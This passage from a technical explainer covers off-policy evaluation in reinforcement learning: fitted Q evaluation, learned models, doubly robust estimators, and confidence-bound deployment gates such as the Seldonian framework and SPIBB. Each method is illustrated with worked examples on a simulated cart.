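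The logging policy that gives the most accurate estimate can be unsafe. Suppose that the cart's owner weights each move separately and already knows the rewards. The ideal logging policy for estimating the candidate's reward is then *p* = 2/3. A fast move has a weight of 0.75 and a slow move a weight of 1.5, so every move contributes exactly 1.5 and the estimate has no sampling error. But this policy causes 0.13 collisions per run, which exceeds the limit of 0.12 and is more than the candidate causes.

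## Mathematical results: learned value functions and learned models

Importance weights require no knowledge of the environment, but on long runs they can require impossibly large logs. The main alternative is to use the log to learn either the action values directly or a model of the environment in which to simulate the candidate policy. Both can need far less data than whole-trajectory weights, but they rely on assumptions that often cannot be tested from the log. When those assumptions fail, more data may not help.

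### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) solves the Bellman equation by repeated regression. Its input is a list of single recorded steps, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The analyst starts from any guess $Q_0$, such as zero everywhere. In round *k*, every recorded step gets a target, which is its reward plus the discounted value that the previous round predicts for the candidate's next action:

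$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s_i')\,Q_{k-1}(s_i',a').$$

The analyst then fits a new function to these targets:

$$Q_k=\arg\min_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(s_i,a_i)-y_i\big)^2 .$$

*F* is the *function class*, the set of functions the regression can choose from, such as tables or neural networks of a given size. After *K* rounds, FQE estimates J(π) by averaging $\sum_a\pi(a\mid s_1)\,Q_K(s_1,a)$ over the recorded starting states. FQE doesn't use the logging policy's probabilities, so it works even if nobody recorded them.

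For the two-move cart, the table needs only four entries, one for each combination of speed (slow or fast) and moves left (one or two). In the first round, all predictions are zero, so the targets are the immediate rewards, 1 for slow and 2 for fast. In the second round, the last-move values stay the same, and the targets for the first move add 1.5, the average value of the candidate's last move. The first-move values become 2.5 for slow and 3.5 for fast, as in the direct Bellman calculation. A third round changes nothing, and the final average is 3.0.

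This estimate is exact once the log contains one example of each entry, because the cart's rewards are fixed. The owner estimates the cost value with the same procedure, using collisions in place of rewards. Collisions are random, so this estimate needs more data. A log of 1,000 runs has about 200 fast first moves and 200 fast last moves, which gives the estimate a standard error of about 0.015. The true cost value is 0.10.

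If the cart had always driven slowly, the log would have no data on fast moves, and the estimate would depend on how the regression extrapolates to them. A regression that ignored the action would fit the log perfectly, but it would give fast moves the value of slow ones and so estimate a reward of 2.0 and a cost of zero. With importance weights, a low average weight would at least have indicated the problem.

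### What the error depends on

Le and colleagues proved a bound on the error of FQE. They state it for costs between 0 and $\bar C$ per step, but rewards work the same way. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\left|\hat J_C(\pi)-J_C(\pi)\right|\le\frac{\gamma^{1/2}}{(1-\gamma)^{3/2}}\left(\sqrt{\beta_\mu}\,\big(2d_F^{\pi}+\varepsilon\big)+\frac{2\gamma^{K/2}\,\bar C}{(1-\gamma)^{1/2}}\right),$$

provided that the number of recorded steps is at least of the order

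$$n\sim\frac{\bar C^4}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\log\frac K\delta+\dim_F\log\frac{\bar C^2}{\varepsilon^2}+\log\dim_F\right).$$

The term ε is the sampling error. Halving it takes about four times as much data, and more flexible function classes, which have a larger $\dim_F$, need more data. Earlier analyses of related algorithms required data in proportion to 1/ε⁴ rather than 1/ε². There is little room to improve on 1/ε². *Computationally Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with All-Policy Linear Realizability* (2026) proves that the related task of finding a policy within ε of the best requires data in proportion to 1/ε² even with one decision, two actions, exactly linear values and a uniform logging policy.

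The last term comes from stopping after *K* rounds, and it shrinks exponentially as *K* grows. The factor at the front, which reflects the length of the run, is 30 for γ = 0.9 and 995 for γ = 0.99.

The coefficient $\beta_\mu$ measures how far the data is from the states and actions that future decisions could reach. For each number of steps ahead, Le and colleagues divide the probability of reaching a state and action by its share of the logged data. They find the largest ratio over all sequences of policies, then average these maxima over steps with discounting. The coefficient becomes very large in a combination lock, an environment that opens only after one exact sequence of actions. With two buttons and 20 presses, a logging policy that presses at random opens the lock about once in a million attempts.

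In most problems, this is a much milder requirement than overlap of whole trajectories. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) uses a version that considers only the candidate policy. For the 20-move cart, each stage accounts for a twentieth of the recorded moves and the candidate drives fast 2.5 times as often as the logging policy, so the largest ratio is 50. The largest whole-trajectory weight is 2.5 to the power 20, or about 91 million. Doubling the run's length doubles the largest ratio to 100 but squares the largest whole-trajectory weight.

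The remaining term, $d_F^{\pi}$, is the *inherent Bellman error*. Each function in the class has an exact Bellman target, and $d_F^{\pi}$ is the largest distance from any of these targets to the closest function in the class. If $d_F^{\pi}$ is zero, the class is *Bellman complete*. The cart's table is complete, but a straight line or a small network may not be, and in that case more data does not reduce this error.

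Enlarging the function class can increase the inherent Bellman error because, as Jiang and Xie point out, the class must also be able to represent the targets of the added functions. A bigger neural network is therefore not a reliable remedy, although Le and colleagues assume that a sufficiently expressive class makes this error small. They also note that analysts generally cannot estimate the error from data. The bound explains when FQE should work, but two of its terms are unknown, so it cannot serve as a margin of safety in a deployment gate.

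### How errors spread backwards

An exact identity, which Jiang and Xie call Bellman error telescoping, shows where the errors come from. If an analyst uses any function *f* as the action value, the error in the resulting estimate is

$$J_f(\pi)-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi}}\big[f(s,a)-(\mathcal T^{\pi}f)(s,a)\big],$$

where $\mathcal T^{\pi}f$ is the exact Bellman target and $d^{\pi}$ is the discounted distribution of states and actions that the candidate visits. Only errors on the candidate's own path matter. But the regression minimises errors over the log, so an action that the candidate often takes and the logger rarely took can have a large error at almost no cost to the fit.

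Suppose the log has only a few records of the fast move at the last stage, and the regression overestimates that move's value by 0.4. The candidate takes the fast move half the time, so the estimated value of the last state is 0.2 too high. Every earlier target includes this value, so the estimate for the whole 20-move run is also 0.2 too high, even if the other 19 moves have thousands of records each. If the regression has the same error at all 20 stages, the total error is 4, on a true value of 30.

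Besides adding up, errors can multiply from one round to the next. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that FQE can diverge even with infinite data, exact fitting and a one-parameter linear class that contains the true values. Suppose state A always leads to state B, B leads back to itself, and all rewards are zero, so both true values are zero. The analyst predicts *w* for A and 2*w* for B, so *w* = 0 is correct. But if the current guess is *w* = 1 and γ = 0.95, the target for both states is 1.9, and no *w* other than zero gives A and B the same value. With equal numbers of records from A and B, the least-squares fit is *w* = 1.14. Each round multiplies *w* by 1.14 again, and after 50 rounds it is about 700.

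Adding more records in the same proportions would not help, but changing the proportions would. A candidate that starts in A spends 5% of its discounted time there and 95% in B. If the records had those proportions, each round would multiply *w* by 0.96, and the error would shrink toward zero.

*Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) turns this observation into a general method. The method weights each recorded step by how often the candidate would visit that state and action, relative to how often they occur in the log, and otherwise leaves FQE unchanged. With exact weights and the paper's default setting, each round multiplies the error by at most √γ, and the class need not be Bellman complete. In practice the analyst must estimate the weights. Errors in the weights enter the bound multiplied by the amount that the class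 fails to represent the targets, so their effect is small if either is small.

Their test with estimated weights used a simulated pole-balancing task with 25,000 recorded steps per log. The average error fell from 6.00 to 5.15, and the new method was more accurate on 44 of 50 logs, a consistent but modest gain. The median effective sample size was 76% of the log, so the logging policy and the candidate already overlapped well. In small problems built to have a severe mismatch, ordinary FQE converged slowly or diverged, while the version with exact weights stayed stable. The theory covers only convex function classes, which exclude standard neural networks of fixed size.

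An analyst could avoid the repeated fits by searching for a single function that minimizes the squared error in the Bellman equation. But this error includes random variation in the next state, and the amount it adds depends on the function being tested. Removing it directly requires two independent next states from the same state and action, which only a simulator can provide. Minimax methods use a second function class to detect violations of the Bellman equation, but that class must be rich enough to find them.

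### Lower bounds for linear functions

No algorithm can avoid the problem in general. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, assumed that every policy's action values are exactly linear in *d* known features, and that the log covers all the features as evenly as possible. Ordinary regression would then work well for a single decision, but they proved that for *H* decisions any algorithm can need on the order of (*d*/2)^*H* samples.

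In the construction with eight features, each level has four ordinary states and one special state, and the log contains only the ordinary states. The special state's feature vector is half the sum of the four ordinary states' feature vectors under one of the two actions, so a linear function must give it twice their common value. The same action leads from every ordinary state to the special state on the next level, so values double at each level going back to the start. On the last level, the ordinary states give a reward of +1 or −1, with an average of either 0 or 1/1,024.

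After ten doublings, the value of a policy that starts in the special state is either 0 or 1. The only evidence in the log for which value is correct comes from flips of a coin that is either fair or very nearly fair. Telling the two coins apart takes on the order of a million samples after ten doublings and about a trillion after 20.

Estimating a policy's value can require many samples even when the log covers the states that the policy visits. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows this with a construction in which a run has only three steps, two features capture the true values, and no state-action pair is more than 16 times as likely under any policy as in the log. The number of samples must still grow at least with the cube root of the number of states, which is effectively unlimited when the states are camera images.

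Stronger assumptions, such as Bellman completeness together with good coverage, make evaluation feasible again. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) proves that evaluation is also feasible without completeness if the data records whole trajectories instead of separate steps, coverage is good, and every policy has linear values. Whole trajectories do not help if only the candidate's values are linear. For that case, *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (2024) cites a lower bound on the amount of data needed that is exponential in the length of the run.

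A candidate close to the logging policy also avoids the problem. Wang and colleagues bound the squared error by a product with one factor per step. Each factor measures the mismatch between the log and the candidate's next step. Over 20 steps, a factor of 1.1 gives a product of 6.7, while a factor of 2 gives about a million. Staying close to the existing policy therefore helps regression for much the same reason it helps importance weighting.

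### Simulating the candidate in a learned model

For a *model-based estimate*, the analyst uses the log to estimate how runs start and how likely each next state is after each action, then simulates many runs of the candidate in this learned model and averages the returns. With a complete table of states and actions, this gives the same result as FQE. The video models that predict a robot's camera images are a far more elaborate version of this method.

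Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, identify two sources of bias. The first is missing data: when the log has none for some state and action, the analyst has to assume something about what follows. The second arises when the true environment is outside the set of models under consideration, which makes the estimate converge to a wrong value as the log grows.

Small errors in a model can compound over a run. Suppose a collision now ends the cart's run, and the learned model's estimate of the chance of a collision on a fast move is 8% instead of the correct 10%. The candidate still earns 1.5 per move on average.

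| Maximum moves | True value | Value in the model | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.925 | 2.940 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 19.2 | 20.9 | 9% |
| 100 | 29.8 | 36.9 | 24% |

The model's error is the same on every move, but the simulated cart survives longer than the real one, and the difference grows. In a more complex environment, an early error can also take the simulated run into states that the log barely covers, where the next prediction is likely to be worse.

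Hanna and colleagues bound the bias for runs of *L* steps with rewards of at most $r_{\max}$:

$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)|\le 2\sqrt2\,L\,r_{\max}\sqrt{\epsilon_0+\sum_{t=1}^{L-1}\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\rho_{1:t}\,\epsilon(s_t,a_t)\big]} .$$

Here $\epsilon_0$ is the KL divergence between the true and learned distributions of the starting state, and $\epsilon(s,a)$ is the same divergence for the next state. The importance weight $\rho_{1:t}$ appears because errors matter more where the candidate policy goes more often than the logging policy. The bound is very loose. For 20 steps, rewards of up to 2 and a divergence of 0.001 at every step (about the divergence between a 10% and an 11.4% chance), it allows an error of almost 16. Hanna and colleagues therefore use it to identify risky settings and do not subtract it from their estimates.

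Jiang and Xie show that a model's one-step errors translate into Bellman errors, so the telescoping identity also applies to models. If the true model is in the class and the log covers the candidate's states and actions, the total error grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the length of the run. Fitting a model to the log does not remove the need for coverage, because the model can be accurate on nearly every recorded step and still be wrong about what happens after the candidate takes actions that are rare in the log.

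### The doubly robust estimator

The *doubly robust estimator* uses learned action values $\hat Q$ and corrects their errors with importance weights. Per-decision importance sampling can be written as a recursion, $D_t=\rho_t(r_t+\gamma D_{t+1})$, where $\rho_t$ is the weight of the single action at step *t*. For any $\hat Q$, the average of $\rho_t\hat Q(s_t,a_t)$ over the logger's choices is

$$\sum_a\mu(a\mid s_t)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s_t)}{\mu(a\mid s_t)}\,\hat Q(s_t,a)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s_t)\,\hat Q(s_t,a)=\hat V(s_t).$$

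Subtracting $\rho_t\hat Q$ and adding $\hat V$ therefore leaves the expected estimate unchanged. The result is the recursion that Jiang and Li proposed:

$$D_t=\hat V(s_t)+\rho_t\big(r_t+\gamma D_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big),\qquad D_{T+1}=0 .$$

The estimate of J(π) is the average of $D_1$ over the recorded runs.

If the weights are right, the estimate is unbiased however bad $\hat Q$ is, because the two added terms cancel on average. The estimate is also unbiased if $\hat Q$ is right and the weights are wrong. At the last step, the expression in brackets averages zero for each action, so multiplying it by the wrong weights adds no bias, and the average of $D_T$ is the true value of the state. The same argument applies to each earlier step in turn.

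A cart that makes a single move illustrates both cases. The true action values are 1 and 2, and the candidate's value is 1.5. The wrong action values in the table are 1 and 1.5. The wrong weights are calculated as if the logger drove fast 25% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

| | Weights alone | Action values alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the action values are wrong | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
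| Only the weights are wrong | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Both are wrong | 1.33 | 1.25 | 1.45 |

When the weights and the action values are both wrong, the doubly robust estimator's error of 0.05 is the product of two mistakes. The wrong weights give fast moves a total weight of 0.4 instead of 0.5, which is 0.1 too low, and the learned value of a fast move is 0.5 too low. The doubly robust estimator is also more precise than weights alone. With correct weights and wrong action values, its standard deviation per record is 0.5, compared with 1.75 for weights alone.

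To keep the estimate unbiased, the analyst must learn $\hat Q$ from different runs than those used for the correction. To avoid wasting data, Jiang and Li split the log in two, learn $\hat Q$ from each half, correct it with the other half, and average the two estimates.

The doubly robust estimator can still have a very high variance. Jiang and Li divide the variance into parts due to the logger's choice of action, random rewards and random changes of state. A good $\hat Q$ reduces only the first part. On the 20-move cart, a perfect $\hat Q$ makes the reward estimate exactly 30 on every run, because the rewards are fixed. Collisions are random, so the method hardly improves the cost estimate. With 1,000 recorded runs and a true cost value of 1.0, the standard error is 1.40 for per-decision weights and 1.23 for the doubly robust estimator with perfect action values. The latter matches Jiang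 and Li's lower bound for unbiased estimators that do not assume a complete state.

Hanna and colleagues use Thomas and Brunskill's version, which normalises the weights. It converges to the true value even if the learned model is wrong. But when the weights vary greatly, the model alone can be more accurate on a log of realistic size.

### What each method needs

An analyst who accepts that the state is complete can replace the trajectory weights in the doubly robust estimator with state-visit weights. On the cart, this reduces the standard error of the cost value from 1.23 to 0.05. Van der Laan and Kallus show that their method can recover both the action values and the visit ratios if the log has good coverage and both function classes contain the truth. A doubly robust estimator can then reach the lowest possible variance in large samples if the product of the two estimation errors shrinks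 fast enough, so neither estimate has to be especially accurate by itself.

The standard errors below are for the cart's cost value, estimated from 1,000 recorded runs of 20 moves each. Running the candidate policy itself 1,000 times would give a standard error of 0.03.

| Method | What it needs | How it fails | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-decision weights | Known logging probabilities, overlap | Variance explodes on long runs | 1.40 |
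| Doubly robust, trajectory weights | Correct weights or correct action values | Random costs and transitions keep the variance high | 1.23 |
| FQE | Complete state, coverage, a class that can represent the targets | Bias or divergence | 0.05 |
| Learned model | Complete state, coverage, a class that contains the true environment | Bias that compounds over the run | 0.05 |
| Doubly robust, state-visit weights | Complete state, coverage, correct visit weights or action values | Bias if both are wrong | 0.05 |

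The three small standard errors all depend on the assumption that the state is complete. Suppose that, because of the unrecorded brake heat, a fast move has a 20% chance of a collision if the previous move was also fast, and 10% otherwise. The logger seldom drove fast twice in a row, so after the first move, fast moves in the log have a collision rate of 12%. The candidate's rate would be 15%. All three methods would estimate a cost value of about 1.19, with a standard error of about 0.05, when the true value is 1.48. If the limit were 1.3, a gate would probably approve the candidate, and a larger log would shrink the standard error without correcting the estimate. Trajectory weights would still give an unbiased estimate, but its standard error would be larger than the cost being estimated. For this reason, Jiang and Li are reluctant to rely on such assumptions when evaluating a policy, though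 they consider them acceptable when training one.

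## Statistical guarantees: turning an estimate into a decision to deploy

Every estimate of a policy's value contains some error, and a deployment rule that ignores this error will often lead to wrong decisions. Suppose the cart's owner deploys any candidate whose estimate exceeds the baseline's value of 2.4. If the errors are symmetric, a candidate as good as the baseline passes half the time, and a slightly worse one passes almost as often. The problem gets worse if the owner also uses the estimates to choose the candidate.

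### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose several teams each propose a policy for the cart, and every policy has a true value of 2.4. The owner estimates each value with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard error of 0.15, then picks the policy with the highest estimate.

| Policies compared | Average estimate of the winner | Chance that it exceeds 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
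| 1 | 2.40 | 50% |
| 2 | 2.48 | 75% |
| 10 | 2.63 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 2.78 | almost 100% |

Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but the highest one is likely to be too high. If the owner estimated that policy's value again from new runs, the result would average 2.40.

A learning algorithm makes the same mistake on a larger scale, because it searches a vast number of policies for the one that looks best on its data. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, observed this in a simulated grid with 25 squares and four actions. The policy that produced the log took some actions so rarely that even large logs contained only one or two examples of them. When those examples happened to turn out well, ordinary learning produced a policy that relied on those actions. The learned policies beat the old one on average, but some were catastrophic.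 An estimate of such a policy's value from the same log would also have been too high, because it would have used the same lucky examples.

### Testing one candidate on held-out data

The standard remedy is to choose the candidate on one part of the log and test it on another. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes a complete procedure for doing this. The user sets a minimum acceptable value, $\rho_-$, which is usually the baseline's value, and an error probability δ, such as 5%. The algorithm uses a fifth of the recorded runs to pick a single candidate, and the rest to compute a lower confidence bound on that candidate's value. If the bound is at least $\rho_-$, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the baseline stays in place.

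For the cart, suppose the owner has 1,000 held-out runs of two moves each, and the estimate for the candidate equals its true value of 3.0. With whole-trajectory weights, the standard error is 0.153. The one-sided 95% lower bound is

$$3.0-1.645\times0.153\approx2.75 .$$

This bound is above 2.4, so the candidate passes the reward test. It must still pass a collision test, which requires an upper bound on the cost value. If the 1,000 runs were the whole log and the owner used 200 of them to choose the candidate, the bound from the other 800 would be about 2.72.

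When searching for a candidate, the algorithm uses the training set to predict the lower bound that each policy would get on a test set of the planned size. Among the policies predicted to pass the test, it picks the one with the highest estimated value. If none are predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest predicted bound.

With few runs, this search can overfit and choose a policy that looks excellent in training but fails the test. To prevent this, Thomas and colleagues also tried limiting the search to mixtures of a new policy and the initial one, using cross-validation to set the proportions. With equal proportions, the cart's probability of a fast move, initially 0.2, had to stay between 0.1 and 0.6.

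The procedure guarantees that

$$\Pr\big(\text{the algorithm returns a policy with } J(\pi)<\rho_-\big)\le\delta .$$

Setting δ = 0.05 limits how often the test accepts a bad policy, but it doesn't mean that 95% of the deployed policies are good. That share also depends on the quality of the candidates. Suppose 100 candidates are tested separately, and ten are better than the baseline. If the test accepts eight of those ten and 5% of the other 90, then four or five bad policies are deployed along with the eight good ones, and more than a third of all deployed policies are worse than the ones they replaced.

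### The Seldonian framework

Thomas and other researchers later generalised this design into the *Seldonian framework*, named after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user describes unacceptable behaviour with a function *g* that is positive when a policy misbehaves. An algorithm *a* that receives a log *D* is Seldonian if

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le0\big)\ge1-\delta .$$

For the cart's reward test, *g* is 2.4 minus the policy's value. A user can add more functions, each with its own error probability. The algorithm's designer has to ensure the guarantee holds, so the user doesn't need to tune anything to get it.

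The framework allows an algorithm to return "No Solution Found" because a small log may not contain enough evidence to approve any policy, even a good one. But an algorithm that always returned "No Solution Found" would also satisfy the definition, so meeting the guarantee doesn't show that an algorithm is useful. Users also need to know how often it approves policies that are really better.

### Concentration inequalities, Student's t and the bootstrap

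That depends heavily on how the algorithm computes the lower bound. Let $X_i$ be the weighted return of run *i*, which is its return times its importance weight. Each method below computes the bound by subtracting a margin from the average of the $X_i$.

A *concentration inequality* gives a bound that holds for any number of runs and any distribution within stated limits. The simplest, Hoeffding's inequality, uses only the range *b* of the weighted returns, and its margin is $b\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. This is wasteful with importance weights, because one rare, very large weight determines the whole range. Thomas and colleagues use a version that caps every $X_i$ at some value *c* and takes the observed variance into account:

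$$L=\bar X_c-\sqrt{\frac{2s_c^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where $\bar X_c$ and $s_c^2$ are the mean and variance after capping. Capping can only lower the average, so the result is still a valid lower bound. The algorithm uses a twentieth of the data to choose *c* and computes the bound on the rest.

*Student's t* uses the margin $t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\,s/\sqrt n$. It assumes that the average of the weighted returns is roughly normally distributed, which is true for a large enough log.

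The *bootstrap* uses the log to estimate the distribution of the average. The analyst draws *n* runs at random from the log, with replacement, computes their average, and repeats this perhaps 2,000 times. The simplest 95% lower bound is the value that 5% of these averages fall below. Thomas and colleagues use a refinement called BCa, which corrects for skew. As Hanna and colleagues explain, the bootstrap assumes that the log is representative, which may be false for any log of finite size. Its error rate is therefore approximately δ, whereas a concentration inequality keeps it at or below δ.

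The table shows all four bounds for the cart, using a log in which every type of run occurs exactly as often as expected. The cap is 25, the largest possible weighted return. The bootstrap figures are approximate.

| Method | Main assumption | 95% lower bound from 1,000 runs | Runs needed to reach 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Known range | 2.06 | 2,400 |
| Capped inequality | No negative weighted returns | 2.37 | 1,080 |
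| Student's t | Average is roughly normal | 2.75 | 180 |
| Bootstrap (BCa) | Log is representative | 2.77 | Under 180 |

From the same log and the same estimate of 3.0, the first two methods lead to refusal and the others to approval. Rescaling the returns also matters. Thomas and colleagues convert returns to a scale from 0 to 1 before weighting them. For the cart, this removes the return of 2 that every run earns, and the capped inequality then gives a bound of 2.68, which passes.

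To check error rates, Thomas and colleagues drew samples from a skewed distribution resembling weighted returns, with a known mean. In 100,000 trials at each sample size, the capped inequality never gave a 95% bound above the true mean. With Student's t, the bound exceeded the true mean in less than the permitted 5% of trials for small samples, and the rate approached 5% for large ones. The bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5% at all sample sizes. Student's t is often too conservative here because most logs contain too few of the rare large weights, which lowers the estimate and leads to refusals to deploy. When the estimated quantity is a cost rather than a reward, the same shortage makes a policy look safer than it is.

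They then ran the whole procedure on Mountain Car, a standard simulated problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. With the capped inequality, the procedure found improvements from 900 runs, or from 400 when it limited the distance from the initial policy. With the bootstrap, a version that collects data in rounds found them from as few as 50. The procedure wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6% of the time with every type of bound, far below the 5% limit. It made no errors in a small grid problem or in an advertising problem based on a company's data. These low error rates probably also reflect the quality of the candidates, since the test has few chances to approve a bad policy when the search rarely proposes one.

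Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm *safe* if its guarantee relies only on the basic model of the environment, and *semi-safe* if it also relies on a false but reasonable assumption, such as normality. They argue that this extra assumption may matter less than the basic model's assumption that the environment stays the same. In advertising, for example, users' behaviour changes, so companies often retrain their policies every day.

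### Errors that the bound does not cover

All these margins measure sampling error. If an analyst bootstraps a learned model, each resampled log produces a model with the same gaps, and the interval can be narrow around a wrong value. In the earlier example with hot brakes, resampling would have reproduced the underestimated cost. Hanna and colleagues suggest making pessimistic assumptions about actions that are missing from the log, which helps keep the lower bound from being too high, but doesn't help if no model under consideration matches the real environment.

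Feng, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics*, derived a bound from action values instead of importance weights. From a chosen class of functions, they keep those that satisfy the Bellman equation on the logged data about as well as the true action values would. The lower bound is the lowest policy value implied by any of these functions. To measure how badly a function violates the equation, they multiply its errors at pairs of recorded steps, giving more weight to pairs whose steps are similar. This method doesn't need two independent next states from the same state and action.

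Like fitted Q evaluation, the method avoids importance weights but relies on a complete state and a suitable function class. If the class leaves out the true action values, the policy's true value can fall below the computed lower bound, however large the log, and it may be impossible to tell from the log whether the class includes them. A bound based on importance weights doesn't need this assumption about the class, but it often leads the owner to refuse deployment when runs are long.

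### False refusals and the Mountain Car experiment

A gate makes a *false acceptance* when it approves a policy worse than the baseline, and a *false refusal* when it rejects a better one. The guarantee limits only false acceptances. The cart's candidate has a true value 25% higher than the baseline's, yet with a 95% bound from Student's t, it passes on only about a quarter of logs with 100 runs, compared with about 99% of logs with 1,000 runs. The owner can reduce false refusals with more data, a more precise estimator or a larger δ, but a larger δ allows more false acceptances.

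Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018), in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, point out that gates based on importance weights are more likely to approve good candidates that are close to the logging policy. On the 20-move cart, with 1,000 recorded runs and normalised weights, the cautious candidate (*p* = 0.3) is worth 26 and has a theoretical lower bound of about 25.7, above the baseline's 24. The better candidate (*p* = 0.5) is worth 30, but its standard error of 17 puts its lower bound at about 2, so it is refused. Cohen and colleagues suggest running several different approved policies instead of one, so that a wider range of future candidates has a fair chance of passing when evaluated on the combined log.

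Jiang and Li tested how a more precise estimator affects both kinds of error. They used Mountain Car with runs of 100 steps, and a logging policy that chose among three actions at random. They learned policies from 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the log and mixed each one with the logging policy in ten different proportions. This gave 40 candidates, which they evaluated on the runs not used to train them. They scored each candidate by

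$$\hat J(\pi)-C\,\widehat{\mathrm{SE}},$$

where *C* sets the level of caution, and picked the highest score. If no score exceeded the logging policy's value, they kept the logging policy.

The doubly robust estimator led to much larger improvements than per-decision importance weights, mainly because the weights alone could not justify approving policies that differed much from the logging policy. Both estimators did best with *C* = 0, which means no safety margin. But nearly all the candidates in this experiment were good, so approving every candidate would also have done well.

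Jiang and Li therefore repeated the experiment with the learning step reversed, so that it searched for the worst policies instead of the best. Smaller values of *C* now led to more harmful choices. At the same *C*, the doubly robust gate was about as safe as the one based on weights alone, so its larger gains in the first experiment did not come from accepting harmful policies more readily. The experiment shows that a gate should be tested on bad candidates as well as good ones. It doesn't establish a particular error rate, because the formula doesn't correct for picking the highest of 40 scores, which raises the chance of choosing a policy whose score is high by luck.

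*Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) studies single decisions, such as how to rank search results. Because the current policy's value is also uncertain, its rule deploys a new policy only if the lower bound on the new policy's value is at least as high as the upper bound on the current policy's value. For the cart, 1,000 runs give the baseline an upper bound of about 2.43, well below 2.75. If each bound fails with probability at most 5%, the chance of a bad deployment at any given check is at most 10%.

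They saw no bad deployments in their simulations. But on two of three ranking datasets with nearly random clicks, the gate never deployed anything, while less cautious methods improved. A simpler gate that compared the estimates directly also made no bad deployments, and it often improved faster. That result is weak evidence against safety margins, because each new policy started as a copy of a mediocre current policy that was easy to improve. There were probably few bad candidates to reject, as in Jiang and Li's first experiment.

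### Copying the baseline where data are thin

A held-out test accepts or rejects a whole policy, even if only a small part of it is uncertain. Laroche and colleagues deal with the uncertain parts separately. Their method, *safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping* (SPIBB), counts how often each action occurs in each state of the log. If the count is below a threshold $N_\wedge$, the new policy must take that action with the same probability as the baseline. It can redistribute the remaining probability among the well-recorded actions. ("Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline and has nothing to do with resampling.)

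Suppose the cart also has a medium speed, and in some state the baseline drives slowly 70% of the time, at medium speed 25% and fast 5%. The threshold is 10, and the log has hundreds of slow and medium moves in this state but only four fast ones. The new policy must drive fast 5% of the time, even if all four fast moves went well. The other 95% goes to slow or medium speed, whichever has the higher estimated value. A variant of the method lets the new policy take the uncertain action less often than the baseline, but never more often.

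Laroche and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's value is no more than ζ below the baseline's, where

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}}-\big(\hat J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi_b)\big).$$

Here |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and actions, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value, and the last bracket is the estimated improvement over the baseline $\pi_b$. For their grid, with 25 states, four actions, γ = 0.95, a maximum value of 1 and a threshold of 20, the first term is about 128 at δ = 5%. The theorem then guarantees only that the loss is less than 127, which is useless because no policy can lose more than 1. Reducing the first term to 0.1 would require a threshold of about 33 million. The theorem shows why higher thresholds are safer, but the evidence for practical thresholds comes from experiments.

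In the grid experiment, the baseline's value was 0.4 and the best possible was 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 logs and averaged the results over the worst 1%. Ordinary learning often fell below the baseline on this measure, while the SPIBB variant stayed above it. Thomas and colleagues' procedure was nearly safe but improved much less, even with δ set to 0.9. In random problems with a very good baseline, only the SPIBB methods remained safe in the worst 1% of cases, apart from small losses of the kind the theorem permits. With a poor baseline and small logs, they were too cautious, and ordinary learning did better.

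SPIBB also worked with a neural network on a simulated helicopter, using approximate counts based on the distance between states instead of exact counts. Ordinary learning produced policies that were worse than the baseline on average. SPIBB improved the average result, and with thresholds of 8 or more it also improved the average of the worst 10% of runs.

SPIBB requires the baseline's action probabilities, while a held-out test needs only the baseline's value. Its safety theory also assumes that the baseline produced the log. When Laroche and colleagues used logs from a random policy instead, the method was not fully safe with 20 or fewer runs and thresholds of 10 or less. SPIBB always returns a policy, so an owner who wants the option of rejecting it still needs a separate test. Satija, Thomas, Pineau and Laroche combined baseline bootstrapping with Seldonian constraints in *Multi-Objective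 SPIBB* (2021).

### Many candidates and repeated tests

A 5% error probability applies to one test of one candidate policy. Thomas and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that tests two policies on the same data and returns one if either passes. If each test has an error probability of δ, the algorithm's error probability can be as high as 2δ. With ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly passing a policy, the chance of at least one error is about 40%.

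If the owner wants to test *k* candidates, the simplest correction is to use δ/*k* for each. For the cart, this reduces the lower bound for *p* = 0.5 only slightly, from 2.75 to 2.61 with ten candidates and to 2.50 with 100, which is still above the baseline. But these figures rely on the normal approximation far out in the tail, where it is least reliable.

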